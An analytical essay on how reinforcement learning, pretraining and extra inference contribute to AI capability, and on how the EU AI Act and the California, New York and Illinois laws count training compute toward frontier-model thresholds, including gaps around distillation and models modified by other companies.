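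Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that heavier RL, larger inference budgets and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. It also reports no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress stayed steady because recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. That would fit Ord's suggestion that RL helps most on the tasks it covers, though a single benchmark is weak evidence.

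The industry-wide trend may also conceal differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models show no change that year, but their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, large-scale RL for reasoning could explain both speed-ups, with Anthropic beginning to use it about a year after OpenAI.

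METR, by contrast, thinks that AI systems helping with the research probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. It found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The same-loss figures are some evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points in February 2025, when Anthropic introduced extended reasoning. Anthropic's base models also improved between then and April 2026, with loss falling from 0.279 to 0.250, so RL can't be the full explanation. The two explanations are compatible, though. AI assistants could have sped up Anthropic's research by helping it build better RL tasks, which would explain why RL improved so quickly.

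### Pretraining's return in 2026

OpenAI's loss figures also show that post-training no longer accounts for nearly all gains in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the lines, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

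Matching the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 by pretraining alone would require lowering the loss by between 0.06 and 0.11, at the two rates estimated earlier (1.9 and 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss). That would have taken about three to five years at OpenAI's old pace, but takes five to nine months at the 2026 pace. This difference helps explain why OpenAI relied on post-training in the earlier period and why pretraining is attractive again now.

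Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart in much the same way. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which would mean that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

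The bend in the curve may be less sharp than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is a small sample, and Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape. The tokenizer problem could also have made the early years look flatter than they were. Anthropic's curve bends less. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 2.4 times faster, by about 0.043 a year, between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the company's best internal model that November. Mixing released and internal models probably exaggerates the speedup. METR also finds the acceleration at Anthropic less clear, partly because the company's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

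That flat stretch supports a less dramatic explanation from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With those problems solved and plenty of unused compute, the company could train several larger models in quick succession. If this is right, the rate of 0.156 a year shouldn't last, though it is still a real return to pretraining.

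Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration in 2026, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR offered on December 5. Models differ in how good their base model is and in how well they use additional output tokens. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have combined the two in different proportions over time. The capability trend could then stay smooth while the main source of progress changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, and would need to measure the two contributions separately to test it.

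The hypothesis complicates predictions of the post-training share. If the indexes kept rising at the old pace while base models improved several times faster, post-training may have been adding less per year in 2026 than in 2025. Alternatively, a given drop in loss may now yield fewer points. The fall from 3.6 to 1.9 points for each 0.01 drop in loss would suggest this, if it is more than noise. Larsen and colleagues think it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training requires better base models. They consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

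### Compute-equivalent gain

Index points are hard to relate to a law based on FLOP counts. Compute-equivalent gain expresses a technique's benefit as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

The calculation starts from how performance varies with compute in models without the technique. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues found, raising a frontier model's score from 50% to about 69% would take ten times as much compute, so a post-training method that produced the same improvement would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10. A method that raised the score from 50% to 60% would have a gain of about 3.

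The idea of expressing these gains as equivalent increases in training compute comes from a time when post-training used little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques such as tool use, better prompts, programs that direct a model through a task, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most improved performance by as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some by as much as increasing it more than 20 times would. Several of these techniques involve no training, so the study's term "post-training enhancements" covers much more than post-training in the usual sense. The study calculated the gains from other people's results and included no new experiments.

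Epoch AI later estimated that the methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold, which amounts to a gain of about 10. The figure is useful as an order of magnitude, but it varies with the benchmark, because reasoning helps a great deal in competition mathematics and hardly at all in recalling obscure facts. It also includes the benefit of longer answers. Multiplying it by the gains in the 2023 study would count some improvements twice, because reasoning models already do some of what clever prompting used to do.

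Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends another 10% on RL, for a total of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the RL improves reasoning as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, the model performs on reasoning tasks like one pretrained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and given no reasoning training. Even if RL took as much compute as pretraining, the total would only double. A regulator that counted all the RL compute could therefore still miss most of its effect.

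Much of that effect is a one-time change, however. The factor of 10 compares models that have had reasoning training with models that haven't, and every leading developer had adopted that training by 2026. If two reasoning models use similar methods, the one trained with more compute should still usually be more capable, although both will be far more capable than their FLOP counts would have implied in 2023.

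## How far extra inference can replace training compute

A model's capability depends on both its training and how much inference people use on each task. Laws based on training compute leave out inference because they cover or exempt a model before anyone knows how long users will run it. If extra inference can make up for less training, a developer could stay below a threshold and still offer capabilities that lawmakers wanted to regulate. On ordinary reasoning problems, longer answers seem able to replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. They can probably replace more on tasks such as hacking, where a program can check each attempt with little compute.

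In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord described two ways for inference to undermine training thresholds. Users can run a finished model for longer, or a developer can run a model for longer inside the lab, at great expense, and use the results to train a better model that answers well without the extra inference. Ord warned that longer runs could break governance by compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), his revised version for the research group GovAI, says instead that longer runs complicate this kind of governance, but that regulators needn't abandon thresholds on that account.

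### Running a finished model for longer

Raising the inference on a task tenfold can improve performance as much as raising pretraining compute 3- to 10-fold, according to Ord. The Forethought essay turns this into a rule of thumb:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(pretraining compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference)

With 10,000 times more inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷.

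Almost anyone could afford that increase on a few tasks. Suppose the model has 20 billion active parameters and normally answers in 1,000 tokens. An answer 10,000 times as long has 10 million tokens and takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 2N rule, or a little over an hour on one H800 chip at 10% of its peak speed. Attention over such a long text would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with training compute. Giving every customer the same increase would be ruinously expensive, so the concern is mostly about people who need good answers to a handful of questions.

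The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the gains continue over four orders of magnitude. Ord accepts that with many methods, more inference eventually stops helping, but argues that labs are pushing that point back. His evidence is a chart of results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, and scores rose from at most 13% for the smallest reasoning models to 76% for o3 at its lower-compute setting, then only to 88% at its higher-compute setting.

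Ord's rule draws partly on work that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They compared five ways of trading training compute for inference compute, including searching through possible moves, generating many answers and picking one, and prompting a model to reason in steps. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut either kind of compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one. For AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many candidate solutions, they estimated that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

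Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to reduce training compute by at most two or three orders of magnitude, because the techniques interfere with each other. They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failures do little harm. For these tasks, a user could usefully add six orders of magnitude of inference compute to save three of training compute. That is a worse rate than AlphaCode's, but the tradeoff holds over a much wider range.

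### A study of published benchmark results

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's concern against newer data. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty with limits set in training FLOP. It used scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and training compute figures from Epoch AI.

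The main charts use four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. For a second chart, Ruiloba Portilla first grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide.

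In every half-year of releases with enough data to plot, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened or fell. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the number of tokens used to reach the best score grew over time. The rate of improvement per token had no consistent trend. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens, so Ruiloba Portilla concluded that the best performance still requires a lot of both training and inference compute.

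The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day in two sizes, allow a cleaner comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of tokens on harder benchmarks, while the smaller model can handle easier ones. If so, inference is a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks, which worry regulators most. But each model's rate of improvement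 on a benchmark comes from just two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the comparison can't show where either model would stop improving.

### The exchange rate

The study's main result, from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, is that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. To score 70% on that benchmark, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

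Going from 111,300 to 1.6 million tokens is a 14.4-fold increase, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than the headline 1.4. An increase of 1.4 orders would be 25-fold and would take 2.8 million tokens. The lower figure is still within the range of one to two orders that Ruiloba Portilla takes from Villalobos and Atkinson, but it makes inference a better substitute for training than the headline figure suggests.

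Neither figure is precise, because each compute band spans half an order of magnitude. Models in bands one order apart could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders, so saving one full order could require anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 orders of magnitude more tokens.

The increase in FLOP is also smaller than the increase in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. The gap depends on how the developers used the extra training compute. If they split it evenly between parameters and data, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the model 3.2 times larger. The two gpt-oss models differ by a factor of only 1.4 in active parameters.

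| Token increase | Larger model's active parameters, relative to the smaller's | Increase in inference FLOP | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold, from the token counts | 3.2 times | 4.5-fold | 0.7 |
| 14-fold, from the token counts | 1.4 times | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 25-fold, from the headline | 3.2 times | 8-fold | 0.9 |
| 25-fold, from the headline | 1.4 times | 18-fold | 1.2 |

Measured in FLOP, then, one order of inference buys roughly one order of training on this benchmark.

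The improvement from the 14-fold increase in tokens may also come partly from the smaller models' reasoning training, not just their longer answers. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the totals cover one pass through them, the models with more training compute used about 560 tokens a question and the others about 8,100. A model that answers a hard science question in 560 tokens probably isn't reasoning at length first, while 8,100 is typical of a reasoning model. An existing model without reasoning training couldn't get the same improvement just by writing more.

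### Why the best scores can mislead

The curves in Ruiloba Portilla's study connect different models rather than one model run at increasing budgets. The models that write the most tokens also differ in age, size and training from those that write few. A flat stretch could therefore mean that more tokens stop helping, or that the models with the longest answers happen to be weaker.

Averaging the ten best scores is also a problem because the result depends on how many runs fall in each band. The ten best of 100 runs will usually score higher than the ten best of 12, even if the two groups are equally good on average. The bands with the most tokens probably contain few runs, so this alone could flatten the curve.

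Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models, and Epoch AI inferred some of these estimates from benchmark scores. If the study includes those estimates, using them as evidence that training compute predicts scores is partly circular.

The data also include only one answer to each question. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis omits repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and filters them. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest savings from this method.

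An experiment avoids most of these problems by changing only the inference budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They let each model use millions of tokens, summarise its earlier work when the text grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. In some runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct.

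| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems. The other figures suggest that the value of inference depends heavily on the task. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, using 600 times the usual budget brought almost no improvement. In AISI's cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. In a hacking challenge, unlike a medical conversation, an agent can find out whether an attempt worked.

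Extra inference helps more when models can find out which answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by an average of 15.5 points when models learned whether they were correct and 8.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ten leading models also had trouble picking out correct answers, so making many attempts in parallel helped less than it could have. Making single attempts longer led to a plateau.

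AISI's *More compute, more capability* includes the clearest example of inference making up for a weaker model. It measures the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, a weaker recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes, and the best models managed about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the best models reached about 14 hours and the weaker model reached four, which is more than the best models managed with the smaller budget. If the weaker model's progress between the two budgets was steady on a logarithmic scale, it needed about six times as many tokens to match the best models' two hours. Nobody outside the companies knows the training compute of these models well enough to say how many orders of magnitude of it the extra tokens replaced.

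### Running a model beyond what it practised in training

A reasoning model learns during RL to use a certain amount of compute per task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) distinguishes increases in inference up to that amount from increases beyond it. Suppose a developer capped a model at 100,000 tokens per task during training. If its performance stops improving at 100,000 tokens, users gain nothing by paying for a million. If it keeps improving at a million, or a billion, it has what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

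The exact definition ignores a few unusually long training tasks, since a model is unlikely to learn much from them. Let M be the amount of compute per task such that tasks using no more than M account for 99% of the compute in training. Compute extrapolation means that performance continues to improve above M with the same method. Tillman describes it with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of M at which improvement stops. A model that improves until it uses 20M has a ceiling of 20.
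- The slope, p, compares the improvement above M with the improvement that the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted below M, performance at a larger amount x is f(M) + p × (f(x) − f(M)).

For instance, if a model scores 60% at M and the earlier trend predicts 80% at 10M, an actual score of 70% gives a slope of 0.5.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had almost no compute extrapolation, and that labs began to master it only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they don't know how much compute each training task used. AISI's results fit the claim, though. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors.

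This matters a great deal for pre-release tests. If a model lacks compute extrapolation, testers could ask the developer for M, test the model at that budget and be fairly confident that customers won't get much more out of it by the same method. With compute extrapolation, a low score may only mean that the tester's budget was too small. A developer could then release a model after seemingly reassuring tests, and a customer with 20 times the budget could find that it does much more.

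Testing with a bigger budget only partly solves the problem, because testers often lack the time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for heavy use. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, readers can at least tell that the test didn't find the limit.

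### How much a model below a threshold can gain

If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁴ could probably match one at the threshold on problems like those in GPQA Diamond by using 10 to 30 times as many tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson's older estimate and the newer benchmark data roughly agree on this, although the newer data have the weaknesses described above. This gain overlaps with Epoch AI's tenfold gain from reasoning training, so a regulator who multiplied the two would overstate their combined effect.

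The evidence for a gain of three orders of magnitude, as in Ord's example, is much weaker. Epoch AI also finds that training and inference can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. It points out that more RL has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of the long tasks in METR's tests.

Extra inference can replace more training compute on tasks where answers are easy to check, and some of these tasks are dangerous. Someone looking for a software flaw can run thousands of attempts and needs only one to work, so a model trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold might be good enough. Someone planning a biological attack can't test each suggestion as quickly, so extra inference should help less.

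Models above the threshold can use extra inference too. As Ord notes, the most capable systems will still tend to be those with the most training compute, and a threshold remains a fair way to identify them. But if lawmakers chose a threshold because they thought models below it were safe, extra inference weakens their case, and more so as inference gets cheaper.

### Training on the results of longer inference

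Inference inside the lab can raise a model's capability permanently. The simplest version is to have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, test them, and add the best to the pretraining data for the next base model. Ord doesn't consider this very troubling for regulation, since it mainly gives developers more text on which to scale up pretraining. Repeating the process on the same model could matter much more:

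1. The developer takes a model that answers quickly and runs it with a great deal of extra inference, through long reasoning or many attempts. The answers are better but expensive.
2. The developer keeps the best answers and trains the model to produce them directly, without the long reasoning. This is distillation, with the model's own slower work as the teacher.
3. The improved model becomes the new starting point. With extra inference, it gives better answers than the old model could at any price the developer was willing to pay.
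4. The developer repeats the cycle until the model can no longer learn to imitate its slower self any better.

DeepMind used this loop, which researchers call iterated distillation and amplification, to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The starting network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made its play much stronger. The network then learned to predict the search's moves. Each cycle used 25,000 games. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating fell to 3,055, about the level of a professional.

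The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rules determine whether a language model's essay or research plan is good, and errors that the checks miss would become training data. Ord lists other ways the loop could fail, including an early plateau or a need for ever larger models, and noted in October 2025 that no lab had visibly made it work for language models. Developers have completed single cycles, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3, but nobody has published evidence of many cycles in a row, each adding to the last.

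Ruiloba Portilla looked for the conditions that would make the loop practical. Models have been shrinking by a factor of about 0.58 a year relative to the size that Chinchilla, a scaling study, found best for a given amount of training compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps developers that want to generate a lot of training data, but also those that have many customers. The trend is therefore weak evidence that anyone is running the loop.

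The study's other evidence is that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, has fallen 73-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's output price by the number of tokens it used, found the cheapest model at each score level over time, and took the median rate across levels. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold a year, mostly because o1 was so expensive, but only 27-fold if the level that o1 distorts is left out. Epoch AI's estimate for reaching a fixed capability is 5- to 10-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites two estimates for mathematics benchmarks, 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold. Costs are clearly falling fast, but the 73-fold estimate could easily be several times too high.

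A lower price doesn't necessarily mean fewer FLOP. Prices can fall because chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink, and neither changes how much compute the loop adds to the total a law counts. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In each cycle of the loop, the model generates 2 trillion tokens and the developer trains it on the best tenth.

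| | One cycle | Eight cycles | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | 4 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Training on the best tenth | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Both | 5.2 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |

The model passes 10²⁵ FLOP in the eighth cycle if a regulator includes the compute used to generate text, but not until the 34th if the regulator counts only training. Ord reads the EU's threshold as including inference used during training, so the loop's inference would count toward it. However, the developer's duties would begin only when it put the model on the European market, and until then it could keep improving the model in private.

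## What existing laws count towards their thresholds

The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York all count RL towards their compute thresholds, so a model can cross a threshold because of its RL. These laws define "training compute" more broadly than researchers have used the term. Published estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. A common objection to compute thresholds, that they measure pretraining alone and so miss the growth of RL, fits the researchers' usage but not the laws. The laws leave gaps, mainly for distillation and for models that one company pretrains and another trains further.

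A US executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, with reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists no federal threshold to replace it, but the list is incomplete because it omits the state laws.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model. Lawmakers were therefore planning for heavy post-training when it was still rare.

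### The EU's cumulative count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must then evaluate the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2026.

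Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, gives "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as examples of what to count, but doesn't mention RL. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. RL therefore counts, because it updates parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

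The treatment of discarded rollouts is less certain, because the guidelines discuss synthetic data but not rollouts. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning should apply to discarded rollouts. A developer that generates five tokens for each one it trains on would then have to count the compute for all five.

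The EU threshold covers some inference, because the recital lists synthetic data generation, which is a form of inference. Ansari says the threshold doesn't address inference, which is right about inference for users. Even some of that might count, though, if the developer later trains the model on its answers.

The Commission lets providers leave out several kinds of compute:

- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave);
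- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the generation of synthetic data that is open to the public;
- the training of reward models and other auxiliary models;
- the training of a parent model used in distillation.

Distillation is the most important of these exclusions, because several leading developers now train specialist models with RL and distil them into one. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains ten copies as specialists with 10²⁴ FLOP of RL each, using 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. If the developer merges the specialists' weights into one model, the guidelines require it to count all of that compute. If it instead distils the specialists into another copy of the base model, it can leave out their RL. Generating the specialists' outputs and training on them might take 5 × 10²³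 FLOP, so the official total would be 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

The exclusion for public synthetic data is also open to abuse. The Commission made it because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to the company that generated the data, which could publish it and then leave the compute used to generate it out of its total.

### What the states count

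California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total covers the first training run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers generating rollouts as well as training on them.

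New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally had a different definition. It applied only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, but it covered any model distilled from a frontier model, which would have closed much of the distillation gap. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how lawmakers removed both provisions in an amendment signed in March 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

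In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, and its law also takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version of the bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, has the same 10²⁶ threshold and list of training stages.

| Compute | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
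| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, by name |
| RL | Counts, under the general rule | Counts, by name |
| Discarded rollouts | Probably count | Probably count, as part of RL |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not stated |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Excluded if they only taught people something | Not stated |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not stated |
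| Running the teacher to produce training data | Counts, unless the data is public | Not stated |
| Inference for users | Not counted | Not counted |

The state laws are much shorter than the EU's guidelines, so companies have to answer more of these questions themselves. Curl (2025) warns in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities, and release only the smaller one. The teacher could still be a frontier model under SB 53 even if the developer never released it, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training. But this wouldn't bring the smaller model within the law, and the teacher wouldn't be covered either if its training compute were just below 10²⁶ FLOP.

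### When another company modifies a model in the EU

Many companies further train models that someone else pretrained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Changes usually meet this test if they took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

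The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, a company modifying a large model would therefore become a provider after training on less data than one modifying a small model. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would reach a third of the original model's training compute, and it described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Cursor has already gone far beyond a third with Composer 2.5, by its own figures.

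A company may not know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- If the original is any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. (10²³ is the Commission's usual threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all.)

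The second limit, the fallback, is strict enough to matter to small projects. If the earlier guess at the base model's pretraining compute is right, the one-third limit for DaisyRose-27B is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and RadixArk's RL, at about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, is far below it. Under the fallback, RadixArk would be at two thirds of the limit, and would exceed it if its chips had run at 20% of their peak speed rather than 10%. A company in this position therefore has a good reason to estimate the base model's pretraining compute itself, using the model's size and a reasonable figure for the number of training tokens.

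A company may also be able to leave out some of its RL compute. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates as training compute. That clearly includes the compute used to train on rollouts, but a company could argue that it excludes the compute used to generate them.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the threshold, but the first company's own model never crossed it, and the second company ordinarily wouldn't become a provider because it used only 22% as much compute as the first. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

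Successive modifications raise a similar problem. If a second company adds 30% to a model's compute and a third adds 30% to the result, the total rises by 69%, although neither addition passed the test. The guidelines don't specify whether the third company should compare the compute it added with that of the first model or the second.

The Commission has some discretion in these cases. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Companies can contest the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have to supply the evidence, and their duties continue while the Commission reviews their case.

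### One model under each law

Suppose a base model takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and then gets 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If one developer does both, California and New York cover the model only because RL counts, since pretraining alone is below their threshold. In the EU, the base model is already at eight times the threshold, so the RL changes the figure the developer reports but not the model's legal status.

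The results differ much more if a second company does the RL.

| Law | One developer | A second company does the RL |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered by pretraining alone | Both companies covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered because RL counts | Probably neither company covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered because RL counts | Probably neither, unless they acted in concert |
| Illinois, in the earlier version of its bill | Covered because RL counts | Second company possibly covered |

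In the EU, the first company is the provider of a systemic-risk model. The second company becomes a provider as well, because the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used is more than a third of the original model's 8 × 10²⁵, which is about 2.7 × 10²⁵. Its version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. If it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would have used about nine times that. If it knew the original figure and used only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL, it would ordinarily have no provider's duties for the modified model, even though the total would still be above 10²⁶.

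California's law gives a different result because of how it defines a frontier developer, which is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the threshold. The finished model used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model, but the first company used only 8 × 10²⁵ of that and the second only 3 × 10²⁵. Read literally, the law treats neither company as a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the model or disclose its incidents.

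Curl thinks the law probably counts the base model's compute towards the second company's total. Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, if Qwen had taken enough compute. If the base model's compute didn't count, companies such as Cursor could avoid the law by building on open models. The wording about what the person "has used" favours the literal reading, under which a company counts only the compute it used itself and doesn't have to find out how much someone else used. A court could still agree with Curl, because the definition of a frontier model includes compute from the original training run and doesn't specify who must have carried it out.

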